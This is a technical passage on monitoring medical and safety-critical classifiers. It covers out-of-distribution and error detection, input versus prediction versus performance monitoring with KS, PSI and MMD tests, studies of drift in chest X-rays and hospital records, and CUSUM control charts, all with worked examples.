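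Uncertainty-based detectors often mistake photographs that fit more than one class, such as a cat on a sofa, for out-of-distribution (OOD) images. ImageNet contains many such photographs, and a classifier trained on it is often unsure how to label them. When Li and colleagues tested how well uncertainty-based scores separated these photographs from images outside the ImageNet classes, the AUROC was only about 60%. Detectors also miss many OOD images because classifiers are often confident about them. Across 14 networks and three OOD datasets, a threshold on maximum softmax probability (MSP) that accepted 95% of ordinary images also accepted 66.5% of OOD images on average.

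Li and colleagues went on to test the main repairs that other researchers had proposed.

| Proposed repair | Result |
|---|---|
| Combine features with class scores | Helped on pictures of textures, but gave no consistent gain on other OOD datasets |
| Train the classifier to be unsure about a sample of OOD images | Improved detection of most new classes, but cut accuracy by over 10% on altered versions of the known classes |
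| Measure uncertainty about the model's own parameters | Became less useful as the amount of training data grew |
| Add an "anything else" class | Worked only for objects similar to the OOD examples used in training |
| Use larger networks and more training data | Helped slowly; on a hard dataset, over 5% error remained even with the largest network and a classifier trained to separate its ordinary and OOD features |
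| Model the distribution of the images directly | Better models of the training data were sometimes worse at detecting OOD images |

In the test of the "anything else" class, a network learned to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of everything else. It later detected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, as OOD, but could not reliably detect hamsters and mice. The third repair has a problem in principle, because with unlimited training data a model's parameters would no longer be uncertain, but OOD inputs would still exist.

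The last repair can still go wrong, even though estimating how probable each input is under the training distribution seems the most principled approach. Li and colleagues give a simple example. Suppose ordinary inputs are numbers that follow a bell curve centred on 0, and OOD inputs follow one of the same width centred on 2. A perfect model of the ordinary inputs gives −2 and 2 the same probability, so a detector based on it gives them the same score. But −2 is almost certainly ordinary, while 2 is more likely to be OOD. To tell them apart, the detector also needs some information about the OOD inputs.

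Li and colleagues call using ordinary classifiers for OOD detection fundamentally flawed. In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) identify conditions under which an algorithm can learn the task, and show that several earlier negative results become positive under a less demanding definition of learning. These findings don't answer the objection to detectors built on ordinary classifiers, which concerns what the classifier was trained to do.

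Some of the evidence against these detectors also looks different if the goal is to catch the classifier's errors. Li and colleagues count a flag on the photograph of a cat on a sofa as a false alarm, whereas Guérin and colleagues would count it as a success if the classifier had mislabelled the photograph. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective* (2022) criticises the usual tests for penalising detectors that give low scores to familiar images the classifier gets wrong. A flag on an ambiguous chest X-ray, for example, may be especially useful to a hospital. The detectors' results on dogs are still failures by either standard, because a classifier whose only classes are airplanes, cats and trucks cannot label a dog correctly.

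### Scoring detectors by the errors they catch

One could reply to Guérin and colleagues that their objection is weaker for new classes, the usual kind of OOD input in tests. For example, they accept that rejecting a knee X-ray never deprives the hospital of a correct result. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), a survey, defines OOD inputs more broadly, as those to which the model "cannot or does not want to generalize". This definition is close to OMS, but a test that labels images by their source dataset still does not measure OMS. Restricting OOD to new classes also does not help with the 74 ordinary X-rays that the classifier misread in the example above.

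Another reply is to keep the detectors and change how they are tested. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) propose a measure called the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*. Suppose the hospital uses only the classifier's most confident answers and sends the other X-rays to a radiologist. Coverage is the share of answers it uses, and risk is the error rate among them. AURC is the average risk over all levels of coverage, so lower is better.

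Suppose a classifier gets one of four X-rays wrong. If the wrong answer has the lowest confidence, the risk (the share of the answers used that are wrong) is 0 when the hospital uses only the one, two or three most confident answers and 25% when it uses all four, for an average of 6.25%. If the wrong answer has the second-lowest confidence, the risk is already 33% with three answers, and the average rises to about 15%. The average would also rise if the classifier were less accurate. This matters because some detection methods change how the classifier is trained, and such a method may catch more errors only because the classifier makes more of them.

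Jaeger and colleagues used AURC to compare methods from OOD detection and three neighbouring fields. They tested ordinary images, corrupted images, unfamiliar subtypes of known classes, and new classes. No method from the literature beat the classifier's plain softmax confidence (MSP) across the whole range. On one set of medical images with unfamiliar subtypes, the AURC was 6.3% for MSP and 9.5% for Mahalanobis. OOD methods did best when the new classes were very different from the known ones. For example, when a classifier of house numbers received CIFAR-10 pictures, Mahalanobis did slightly better than MSP, at 4.9% against 5.3%.

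Gutbrod and colleagues found Mahalanobis far better than MSP on medical images, but they measured how well each score separated OOD images from ordinary ones, whereas Jaeger and colleagues measured how well it put errors last. This difference may not fully explain why the rankings reversed, because the datasets and networks differed too. Even so, a hospital cannot take a score's success at separating OOD images as evidence of how well it will put errors last.

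Jaeger and colleagues also found that rounding often makes MSP perform worse than it should. When a classifier is very confident, a computer working at the usual 32-bit precision may round many probabilities to exactly 1, so they can no longer be ranked. With one network on CIFAR-10, the AUROC for separating errors from correct answers was 94.9% at 64-bit precision and 85.9% at 32-bit. A hospital whose software rounds exported probabilities to two decimal places would lose even more of the ranking.

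In *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) tested a more recent system that accepts an answer only if its OOD score and the classifier's confidence each pass a threshold. They measured success by F1, which is high when the system accepts most of the correct answers and little else. With CIFAR-100 as the ordinary data and very different images as the OOD data, MSP alone reached an F1 of 57.0%, and adding the best OOD score raised it to 59.2%. When the OOD images resembled the ordinary ones, F1 rose only from 67.4% to 67.7%.

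These gains come partly from the measure itself. It uses the best possible pair of thresholds, and one of the two can be set to let everything through, so adding a second score can never make the result worse. In a more realistic test, Li, Sha and colleagues chose the thresholds using one OOD dataset and applied them to another. The second score then raised F1 from 24.4% to 26.0%, about a third of the gain when the thresholds were chosen on the test images themselves (27.2% to 31.9%).

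### Three monitors for a landing aircraft

If OOD detection and error detection catch different problems, a system could use both. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, tried this on a model that finds the runway in images from an approaching aircraft. The team includes Guérin and Delmas, so the study develops the OMS argument rather than testing it independently.

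Three monitors run in sequence. The operating-conditions monitor uses the aircraft's recorded position and angle to check that it is on a normal approach. An OOD monitor then measures four simple properties of the image, including its brightness and the amount of edges, and rejects the image if any of them is outside the range usual in training. Neither monitor uses the model's output. After the model has run, an OMS monitor compares the model's internal values with those it produced for correct detections in training.

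The model made an error on 20.2% of 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that it had not seen before. The table gives each monitor's performance, calculated from the rates that Dario and colleagues report.

| Monitor | Images rejected | Share of all errors caught | Share of rejections that were errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating conditions | 20.5% | 23% | 22% |
| OOD | 19.1% | 20% | 21% |
| OMS | 10.6% | 20% | 38% |
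| All three | 40.8% | 48% | 24% |

Together, the three monitors caught 48% of the errors by rejecting 41% of the images. The rejections included correct results on 31% of all images. Rejecting the same number of images at random would have caught 41% of the errors. About 20% of random rejections would be errors, so on these images the OOD monitor did hardly better than chance, while the OMS monitor did almost twice as well as chance. These figures count every rejection of a correct result as a loss, but an operator may still want to reject an image taken outside the approved flight conditions even when the model's result is correct. Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors reject too many correct results for use in safety-critical systems.

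The OOD monitor was much more useful on some kinds of damaged images. When the researchers added a moderate amount of random noise, the model got 60% of the images wrong. The OOD monitor caught all of these errors because it rejected every image, whereas the OMS monitor caught only about one in sixteen. Dario and colleagues explain that an OMS monitor relies on the model's internal values, which the noise also disturbs. With a moderate frosted-glass blur, however, each monitor caught only about one in six errors.

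These results support running a simple check on each image file before the classifier sees it, even if the hospital also monitors the classifier's confidence. The check would probably catch a broken detector plate that covers every X-ray in noise. An ordinary X-ray with a faint pneumonia would pass, and if the classifier missed the pneumonia, only a monitor designed to detect wrong predictions would have a chance of catching the mistake.

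### Judging one case at a time

OOD detectors and error detectors both check one image at a time. Suppose the hospital had a perfect error detector, and the classifier's mistakes rose from 5 a day to 15 over three months. The detector would reject 5 images a day at first and 15 at the end. To discover that the classifier had become worse, someone would still have to count the rejections and decide whether the increase was more than chance.

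With a real detector, a hospital may not be able to tell from the number of flags whether the classifier is making more mistakes. Suppose the detector flags 60% of wrong answers and 5% of correct ones, and the classifier makes 10 mistakes in a day's 100 X-rays. The detector then raises 10.5 flags a day on average, 6 for wrong answers and 4.5 for correct ones. If the number of mistakes doubles to 20, the total rises to 16. But if the classifier stays as accurate as before and a new scanner causes the detector to flag 11% of correct answers, the total rises to 15.9.

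Guérin and colleagues mention a definition of OOD for groups of images, in which a set is OOD if the model's accuracy on it falls below a threshold set by the user. They say this definition could be used to detect a drop in performance over consecutive data, but call that "a different problem" from the one most OOD research studies. It would also require the correct answer for every X-ray in the set, and the hospital has almost none of those answers on the day the images arrive.

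## What input monitoring and output monitoring can each detect

A hospital waiting for correct answers can compare this month's X-rays with last year's, or compare the classifier's answers in the two periods. Either comparison can miss a serious decline in accuracy.

### Two meanings of "output"

Papers on monitoring use the word "output" in two senses. Zamzmi and colleagues mean the difference between the model's output and the true label. Kore and colleagues call a method "model output-based" when it uses the classifier's answers without labels. A hospital that installs this second kind of monitor might believe it is tracking errors, when it is only tracking how often the classifier gives each answer.

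Separate names avoid the confusion. Prediction monitoring follows the model's answers alone, while performance monitoring compares those answers with true labels.

"Label drift" is also ambiguous. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 studies, uses it in one place for a change in the model's predictions and in another for a change in the true labels. An epidemic changes both, but a scanner fault that makes the classifier flag healthy people changes only the predictions.

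### Comparing two samples of inputs

Input monitoring usually uses a two-sample test to compare recent cases with reference data. The test checks whether the two sets could plausibly come from the same distribution. Tests differ in how they measure the distance between the sets.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic compares one number per case, such as the patient's age. Let F_ref(x) be the share of reference patients aged x or younger, and F_new(x) the same share among recent patients. The statistic is the widest gap between the two:

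D = max_x |F_ref(x) − F_new(x)|

In the hospital system that Kore and colleagues studied, 6% of patients were in the youngest group (18 to 35), 62% were in the oldest (65 and over), and the remaining 32% were in between. Suppose the youngest group's share doubles to 12% and the oldest group's falls to 56%. The share of patients up to 35 then rises from 6% to 12%, and the share up to 65 rises from 38% to 44%. Both gaps are 6 percentage points, so D is 0.06 if the gap is no wider at any other age.

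Whether a difference of 0.06 is large enough to detect depends on the number of patients. With n reference cases and m recent ones, D exceeds about 1.36 · √(1/n + 1/m) by chance in only 5% of comparisons. With 500 cases in each set, this threshold is 0.086, so the test misses the change in ages. With 4,000 in each set, the threshold is 0.030 and the test detects it. At 100 X-rays a day, 500 cases take five days to collect and 4,000 take forty. Adding reference data helps only up to a point, because with 500 recent cases the threshold stays at about 0.061 even if the reference set is unlimited.

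The population stability index (PSI) first sorts the cases into bins. If p_i is the share of reference cases in bin i and q_i the share of recent ones, then

PSI = Σ_i (q_i − p_i) · ln(q_i / p_i)

For the three age groups, the terms are 0.042, 0 and 0.006, which gives a PSI of 0.048. A common rule of thumb is that a PSI below 0.1 is unimportant and one above 0.25 is a large change, so by that rule the hospital can ignore the extra young patients, even though the difference would be statistically significant in a KS test on 4,000 cases. The results are compatible because the KS test checks whether chance could explain the difference, while the PSI measures how big it is.

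Both statistics are computed on one feature at a time, so they can't detect changes in how features relate to each other. Klaise, Van Looveren and colleagues (2020) point out this drawback in *Monitoring and explainability of models in production*. Suppose most young patients used to be outpatients and most old ones inpatients. If that pattern reversed, the distribution of ages and the share of inpatients could both stay the same.

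Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares all the features together. It needs a function k(a, b), called a kernel, that measures how similar two cases are, from near 0 for very different cases to 1 for identical ones. Its square is

MMD² = mean k(ref, ref) + mean k(new, new) − 2 · mean k(ref, new)

If the average similarity between cases is 0.6 both within each set and across the two sets, MMD² is 0.6 + 0.6 − 1.2 = 0. If the similarity across the two sets drops to 0.5, MMD² rises to 0.2. To test whether that increase could be due to chance, a program pools all the cases, then repeatedly divides them at random into two groups and recomputes MMD². If 20 of 1,000 random divisions give a value at least as large as the original, the p-value is about 2%.

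*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the KS test as a general-purpose choice for samples of moderate size and MMD as effective for data with many features. It adds that MMD depends on a suitable kernel. A kernel that rates nearly every pair of X-rays as equally similar would hide most differences between the two sets.

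An X-ray has too many pixels to compare directly, so a program first reduces each image to a shorter list of numbers. According to Klaise and colleagues, the usual next step is either MMD with random divisions or a separate KS test on each number, with a correction for the number of tests. Without the correction, testing 512 numbers per image at a 5% threshold each would produce about 26 false alarms on average. The simplest correction, Bonferroni, divides the 5% threshold by 512.

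A statistical test can't detect a change that doesn't affect the numbers it compares, so the choice of numbers matters as much as the choice of test. Zamzmi and colleagues found that basic image statistics, such as the mean and spread of the pixel values, were inadequate for telling chest X-rays from other kinds of medical image, so they used features learned by neural networks instead.

### Running the test on the model's predictions

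Black-box shift detection (BBSD) uses the classifier itself to reduce each image to a few numbers, then runs the two-sample test on those class scores or probabilities. It needs no access to the classifier's inner layers, hence the name. Klaise and colleagues credit Lipton and colleagues (2018) with introducing this use of a classifier. For the pneumonia model, a hospital could use a KS test to compare the latest 500 probabilities with 500 from last year. Kore and colleagues used a classifier that produces 14 probabilities per X-ray, one for each finding, so they used MMD to compare them.

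BBSD is well suited to label shift, because the classifier goes on flagging the same share of ill patients and the same share of healthy ones while the proportions of the two groups change. If s is the share of ill patients it flags, f the share of healthy ones and π the share of patients who are ill, the share of all patients it flags is

sπ + f(1 − π)

Suppose a classifier flags 80 of 100 ill patients and 20 of 900 healthy ones, for a total of 100 out of 1,000. If an epidemic raises the number of ill patients to 200 out of 1,000, the classifier will flag 160 of them and about 18 of the 800 healthy patients. The hospital can detect this rise from 100 flagged patients to about 178 without any true labels.

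Prediction monitoring also has a limit that more data cannot remove. An unchanged classifier computes its predictions from the inputs alone, so the distribution of predictions can change only if the distribution of inputs does. Prediction monitoring can therefore detect only changes in the inputs, and it misses those that don't affect the predictions.

Prediction monitoring does not detect input changes that leave the classifier's predictions the same. This is often an advantage, because a harmless change, such as a slight shift in brightness, causes no alarm. But some changes matter even when they don't affect the predictions. Kore and colleagues mention a new disease that a chest X-ray classifier mistakes for normal. If patients with the disease receive the same probabilities as healthy people, prediction monitoring will not detect it, but a test on the image features might.

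### A change that only true labels reveal

Suppose the same classifier reads X-rays from 1,000 patients over ten days. By the current definition of the disease, 100 of them are ill. The classifier flags 100 patients and is right about 80 of them. A medical society then revises the definition, and 60 unflagged patients who used to count as healthy now count as ill.

| | Old definition | New definition |
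|---|---|---|
| Ill and flagged | 80 | 80 |
| Ill but not flagged | 20 | 80 |
| Healthy but flagged | 20 | 20 |
| Healthy and not flagged | 880 | 820 |
| Sensitivity (share of ill patients flagged) | 80% | 50% |
| Accuracy | 96% | 90% |

The classifier now misses half of the ill patients instead of a fifth. But the X-rays are identical, so KS, PSI and MMD are all exactly 0, and BBSD finds no difference because every predicted probability is the same. In practice, the hospital would compare last month's patients with this month's, who would differ slightly by chance, but the tests would raise an alarm no more often than when nothing has changed.

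Performance monitoring can detect the decline, but only if the labels follow the new definition. If the doctors who supply the labels keep using the old one, measured sensitivity stays at 80%. A hospital that follows up only flagged patients would also miss the decline, because 80 of the 100 flags are correct under both definitions. It would have to check some of the patients the classifier did not flag.

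A new scanner can cause the opposite result. Suppose it makes every image slightly brighter without changing any patient's diagnosis or the classifier's answer. A KS test on average brightness could give a D close to 1, its maximum, while sensitivity remains at 80% and accuracy at 96%.

The next table adds two more changes, each in 1,000 patients. In one, a fault in the image-export software erases faint shadows, and the classifier flags only 60 patients, of whom 50 are ill. The other is the epidemic with 200 ill patients.

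| Change | Input monitoring | Prediction monitoring | Performance monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| New scanner, same answers | Alarm | No alarm: still 100 flagged | No alarm: sensitivity 80%, accuracy 96% |
| Export fault | Alarm | Alarm: 60 flagged | Alarm: sensitivity 50%, accuracy 94% |
| Epidemic | Probably an alarm, as more images show pneumonia | Alarm: 178 flagged | Depends on the measure: sensitivity 80%, accuracy 94% |
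| New definition of the disease | No alarm | No alarm | Alarm: sensitivity 50%, accuracy 90% |

The table applies only if each test has enough cases to detect the change. Even then, a change in the number of flags does not distinguish a fault from an epidemic. A fault could also leave the number unchanged, if the classifier missed 30 more ill patients and flagged 30 more healthy ones. Counting flags would miss this fault, although a test on the full set of probabilities might detect it.

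Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) encountered this ambiguity in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, when they simulated monitoring by running past chest X-rays from two British hospital trusts through two commercial classifiers. At the one trust with usable data, they tracked how often each classifier reported each finding, after adjusting for age and sex. Most rates held steady, but one classifier began to report a hazy pattern in the upper lungs more often and two changes in the aorta less often. Without true labels, the researchers could not tell whether the patients had changed or the classifier had started to make mistakes. Some of the alarms may also have been chance, because the researchers ran many charts without correcting for how many they ran.

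Dolin and colleagues turn the earlier comparisons of data and performance into a sequence of statistical tests. If the first test finds a significant shift in the data, the hospital then tests whether performance has fallen by more than the tolerated loss. The shift test has no tolerance, so given enough data it will detect any real difference, however trivial. Dolin and colleagues' test for concept drift includes the true labels, so it could detect the revised definition. A hospital that ran the shift test on inputs alone would miss the revision and so would never test performance.

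### What monitoring systems use in practice

Naveed and colleagues reviewed 100 academic publications and 36 items of "grey" literature, such as preprints, company blogs and the documentation of monitoring tools. They excluded papers that only present a new drift or OOD detector, so their tables reflect what people build into monitoring systems more than what researchers invent.

For drift in the input data, those tables list the KS statistic in 19 of the sources, the stability index in nine and MMD in one. MMD may be rare here because of the kind of data involved, since a table of ages and incomes is easier to test one column at a time than a set of images. For performance, 28 sources use accuracy measured against true labels.

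The most common reason these sources give for monitoring is that a model's performance may decline, but nearly half of the studies describe monitoring that needs no true labels. Naveed and colleagues warn that the shifts label-free methods detect may not always affect performance. In 2020, Klaise and colleagues named the link between label-free measures and performance as one of the main open research topics.

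Dolin and colleagues cite a review which found that only 9% of AI-based healthcare tools registered with the FDA included a plan for surveillance after deployment.

### Chest X-rays during the first wave of COVID-19

Kore and colleagues tested how closely changes in a model's inputs correspond to changes in its performance, using 239,235 chest X-rays from 78,542 patients. The X-rays were taken between January 2016 and December 2020 at a three-site hospital system in Mississauga, Canada. The researchers fine-tuned a classifier on 10,000 other images, whose true labels came from a program that extracts 14 findings from radiologists' reports.

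To look for drift, the researchers compared 500 X-rays from one period of about 30 days with 500 from another, with a 30-day gap between the periods, and repeated this over time. One MMD test used image features from an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and rebuilds the image from them. Another used the classifier's 14 probabilities, and a combined test used both.

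The combined test detected the arrival of COVID-19 and the end of the first wave, though with a delay. The classifier's average AUROC for separating patients with each finding from those without it barely changed. Kore and colleagues conclude that performance is a poor proxy for data drift and that hospitals should therefore monitor the inputs as well.

The same result is less favorable to input monitoring if the main question is whether the classifier still works. Radiologists could plainly see the drift, but it caused no measurable loss of performance, so an alarm would have led the hospital to look for a decline that the labels did not show.

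But a steady average AUROC is weak evidence that the classifier was safe. AUROC depends only on the ranking of patients, so it would not change even if every probability fell by half and most ill patients dropped below a fixed threshold. Averaging over findings also hides changes. When Kore and colleagues artificially raised the share of patients from one hospital site, the averaged measures changed by less than 3%, while scores for individual findings were more sensitive. The labelling program also predates the pandemic, so the test could measure whether the classifier still found familiar categories such as pneumonia, but not whether it recognised COVID-19.

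The drift tests were also less sensitive to some groups of patients than to others. In further experiments, the researchers replaced part of a set of 4,000 X-rays with images from one group of patients. The combined test detected the change when they replaced 5% of the set with images of patients aged 18 to 35, but only at 30% for patients aged 65 and over. Part of this difference comes from the design. Replacing 5% of the set raises the share of young patients from 6% to about 11%, nearly double, whereas replacing 30% raises the share of the oldest group only from 62% to about 73%. The design cannot explain all of the difference, because the tests detected extra inpatients more easily than extra outpatients, even though inpatients were already the majority. Kore and colleagues could not explain the pattern and warn that a monitor may protect some groups of patients better than others.

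Sample size also made a large difference. With 500 X-rays in each set, none of the tested increases in the share of men, up to 50%, brought the p-value below 0.1. With 4,000, the test became significant at an increase of 40%. A hospital that reads 100 X-rays a day would need 40 days to collect 4,000.

A test on the classifier's probabilities alone was nearly as sensitive as the combined test. A hospital without access to image features may therefore lose little sensitivity by testing only the probabilities, at least for changes of this kind.

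### Hospital records and a change of coding system

Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2025) reported a more encouraging result for input monitoring in *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts as an Early Indicator*. They used 239,246 admissions between 2008 and 2019 from MIMIC-IV, a public database of records from a Boston hospital. The task was to use patient characteristics, such as age, and the hospital's diagnosis and procedure codes to predict which patients would die in hospital.

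The researchers trained models on each year's data and tested every model on all 12 years. They also measured, without using the models, how much the data differed between each pair of years. They then sorted the years into two clusters by the similarity of the data, and again by how the models performed. Clustering by data similarity separated 2008–2014 from 2015–2019. For one type of model, clustering by sensitivity separated 2008–2013 from 2014–2019.

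The two groupings agree on 11 of the 12 years. Fisher's exact test, which checks whether two ways of sorting the same items are related, gives a p-value of 0.02. Across two model types, six performance measures and two clustering methods, 23 of 24 such tests gave p-values below 0.05.

These p-values overstate the evidence, because Fisher's test assumes the years could fall into the clusters in any combination. Neighbouring years tend to fall into the same cluster, since many things in a hospital change once and stay changed. If each series split once at a random point between 2008 and 2019, the two splits would fall within a year of each other about a quarter of the time. The dates are also uncertain by up to a year, because the database disguises them to protect patients. Fernández-Narro and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made the break look sharper than it was, though they reached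 the same conclusions when they repeated the analysis with three-year periods.

A better reason to believe in the link is that the cause is known. In 2015 the hospital moved from the ninth to the tenth edition of the International Classification of Diseases, which raised the number of codes from about 13,000 to 68,000. The researchers had grouped the codes of both editions into common chapters, but the change was still visible, and models did best when their training and test data both came from before the change or both came from after it.

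### Why the two studies point in different directions

The Canadian study showed that performance can stay steady even when the data change. In the one large shift in the Boston study, performance changed along with the data. These findings are compatible because only some shifts harm performance.

The two shifts also differed in kind. In Mississauga, the mix of patients changed, but a shadow on an X-ray presumably still indicated much the same thing. In Boston, the same illness could receive a different code after the switch. The models relied directly on those codes, and Fernández-Narro and colleagues found that the relationship between some codes and death had changed as well. P(X) and P(Y | X) had therefore changed together. An input monitor detects such a decline in performance because P(X) has changed, but it would have missed a change in P(Y | X) alone.

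Neither study estimates how often a real loss of accuracy follows an input alarm, which a hospital would need to know before relying on such alarms. The Boston result rests essentially on a single event, and the comparison was made afterward, so it does not show that an input monitor would have given useful warning at the time.

### Why a hospital with true labels still needs input monitoring

Input monitoring is faster than waiting for labels. If diagnoses take three months to confirm, a hospital that reads 100 X-rays a day will read about 9,000 more before it can measure today's accuracy. Kore and colleagues suggest labelling data when a drift alarm goes off, so that the hospital pays for a full evaluation only when the inputs have changed. But the revised disease definition would never trigger the alarm, so the hospital would also need to label a small sample on a regular schedule.

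Broken data feeds are another reason to monitor inputs. Zamzmi and colleagues cite a study which found that CT scans often carry the wrong description, so a model may receive the wrong type of scan. Naveed and colleagues list simple checks that need neither labels nor a two-sample test, such as the percentage of missing values or of records in an invalid format. The hospital can repair a broken feed without first proving that the model's accuracy has fallen.

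Luis and colleagues' input check flagged 78 of 898 X-rays. They attribute 90% of the flags to real problems with image quality, most often poor positioning of the patient, though their counts do not quite add up because they give the categories out of 66 images. The number of flags also does not measure drift, because they set the threshold slightly above the 90th percentile of scores in the same collection of images, so the check was bound to flag a little under 10% of them. The flagged images could still be useful as a list of X-rays to consider retaking.

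Monitoring inputs can also reveal that a measured accuracy is out of date. Kore and colleagues describe a hospital that checks 90 men and 10 women each month to match its patient population. If the classifier is right for 95% of men and 80% of women, the sample gives an accuracy of 93.5%. If the population then changes to 90% women, true accuracy falls to 81.5%, but the monthly sample still gives 93.5%. The labels are all correct, and only a check on the makeup of the patient population would reveal the problem.

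When accuracy falls, the inputs may help explain why. Fernández-Narro and colleagues examined each group of codes separately and found that some became rarer after 2015 while others, such as imaging procedures, became more common, which pointed to the new coding system. Changes in images are harder to explain. A significant MMD on 512 autoencoder features does not identify the cause, and Kore and colleagues write that there is not yet a trustworthy automatic method for finding it. A hospital would probably learn more by comparing records of the scanner, the ward and the patient's age.

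A hospital can trace the cause of a decline in a model's performance only if it has kept the model's input and prediction data. In Luis and colleagues' study, the software deleted raw monitoring data after 30 days, and the researchers lost the input and prediction data from the second trust before they could analyse them. If labels arrived after three months and revealed a decline, a hospital with the same setting would already have deleted the data it needed to find the cause.

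## Detecting change over time without constant false alarms

A hospital that monitors its pneumonia classifier repeats its two-sample tests every day or week for years. It has to choose which days to compare and how to keep false alarms rare, but it can also combine weak evidence from many days.

### Sudden, gradual and seasonal change

Suppose the hospital records one number a day, such as the average OOD score of its 100 X-rays or the share the classifier flags. A new scanner may shift that number overnight, and an ageing population may shift it over several years. Pneumonia is more common in winter, so the share of flagged patients also rises and falls every year even when nothing is wrong.

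In *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement*, Feng, Phillips and colleagues (2022) distinguish isolated changes, which affect a single observation, from sustained ones, which they say typically take a stream of observations to detect because no single case reveals them. For seasonal patterns, they suggest predicting each observation from its known sources of variation and monitoring the residual, the difference between the observed and predicted values. If a classifier normally flags 14% of patients in January and 7% in July, a rate of 12% is 2 percentage points below expectation in January and 5 points above it in July. Estimating the seasonal pattern takes at least a year of data, and preferably several.

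Gradual and sudden changes require windows of different lengths. Suppose the hospital tracks a moving average and raises an alarm when the average is three standard errors from normal. If the daily values are independent with standard deviation σ, the standard error is 0.38σ for a 7-day average and 0.18σ for a 30-day average. The table shows how long the average takes to reach the alarm limit after a sudden, lasting shift, ignoring chance variation.

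| Size of shift | 7-day average | 30-day average |
|---|---|---|
| 4σ | 2 days | 5 days |
| 1σ | Never reaches the limit | 17 days |

The short window detects the large shift sooner because it discards old data quickly. But it never holds enough data to distinguish the small shift from noise, so only a chance fluctuation would push the measurement over the limit.

### Fixed and rolling reference data

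The hospital can compare recent data with a fixed reference period, such as the month in which it validated the classifier, or with a rolling one, such as the previous month. A rolling reference adapts to harmless changes, but it can also hide a slow decline. Suppose the classifier gradually becomes less sensitive, and the share of patients it flags falls from 10% to 7% over a year, about 0.25 percentage points a month. With 3,000 X-rays a month, the difference between two neighbouring months has a standard error of about 0.8 points, so the monthly drop is too small to stand out. A comparison with the first month would show a drop of 3 points after a year, about four standard errors.

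*Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (Franck, Driscoll and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers in quality control and machine learning tend to choose different reference means. In quality control, the reference mean is a target or an estimate from an initial period. Papers on concept drift most often use the average of all observations so far, including the current one. After a month of normal data and a month of shifted data, that average has moved halfway to the new level, so the shift looks half as large as it is.

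A fixed reference can cause persistent false alarms after a harmless change. If the hospital replaces its scanner and the classifier performs well on the new images, every later day still differs from the old reference, and the alarm continues until someone chooses a new reference.

### Three-sigma and CUSUM charts

A control chart plots a statistic over time with limits that mark its normal range. The simplest, the three-sigma or Shewhart chart, raises an alarm when a value x_i falls outside

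[μ_0 − 3σ, μ_0 + 3σ]

where μ_0 is the normal mean of the plotted number and σ its standard deviation. The chart judges each day separately. Seven days in a row at two standard deviations above the mean would raise no alarm, although such a run is extremely unlikely by chance.

The cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, adds up the deviations instead. It keeps one sum for increases and another for decreases:

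S⁺_i = max(0, S⁺_{i−1} + x_i − μ_0 − k)

S⁻_i = min(0, S⁻_{i−1} + x_i − μ_0 + k)

S⁺ and S⁻ both start at 0, and the chart raises an alarm when S⁺ rises above h or S⁻ falls below −h. Subtracting the allowance k from every upward deviation keeps ordinary fluctuations from building up, and S⁺ cannot fall below 0, so a long quiet period does not cancel out a later rise. Franck and colleagues explain that k should be half the smallest shift the user wants to detect quickly, and that h then controls how often false alarms occur. Common choices are k = σ/2 and h = 4σ.

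In the following example, each value is the day's deviation from the normal mean, measured in standard deviations. The true mean rises by one standard deviation on day 4 and stays there.

| Day | Deviation | Deviation minus 0.5 | S⁺ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.8 | −1.3 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| 6 | 1.7 | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| 7 | 0.2 | −0.3 | 1.9 |
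| 8 | 1.3 | 0.8 | 2.7 |
| 9 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 3.8 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 4.2 |

On day 10 the sum passes 4 and the CUSUM chart raises an alarm. The largest single deviation was 1.7, so a three-sigma chart would not have raised an alarm on any day. The sum also gives a rough date for the change. It was last 0 on day 2, which suggests that the shift began on day 3, one day before it actually did.

### How long each chart takes

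The usual way to compare charts is by average run length, the mean number of observations before an alarm. It should be long when nothing has changed and short after a shift.

The average run length of the three-sigma chart follows from the normal distribution alone. With no change, a value falls outside the limits with probability 0.27%, so a false alarm occurs about every 370 days on average (1/0.0027). After an upward shift of one standard deviation, the upper limit is only two standard deviations away, so the daily probability rises to 2.28% and the average run length falls to 44 days.

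CUSUM values depend on each other, which makes the exact calculation harder, but an approximation by the statistician David Siegmund comes close. For the upper sum,

average run length ≈ (e^(−2Δb) + 2Δb − 1) / (2Δ²)

where Δ is the shift minus k, b is h + 1.166, and all quantities are in standard deviations. With no change, either sum can raise a false alarm, which halves the result. The table uses k = 0.5.

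| Chart | Average days to a false alarm | Average days to detect a one-sigma shift |
|---|---|---|
| Three-sigma | 370 | 44 |
| CUSUM, h = 4 | 169 | 8.3 |
| CUSUM, h = 4.77 | 371 | 9.9 |
| CUSUM, h = 5 | 469 | 10.3 |

At the same rate of false alarms, CUSUM detects the shift in about 10 days and the three-sigma chart in 44. CUSUM loses this advantage for large changes. After a jump of four standard deviations, the three-sigma chart raises an alarm on the first day 84% of the time. CUSUM with h = 4.77 does so only about 10% of the time, because a typical day after the jump adds 3.5 to the sum, so it usually takes a second day to reach the threshold.

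These figures apply to independent, normally distributed values with a known mean and standard deviation. A hospital's daily averages may vary by day of the week, and the hospital has to estimate the mean and standard deviation from past data, so false alarms could be considerably more frequent.

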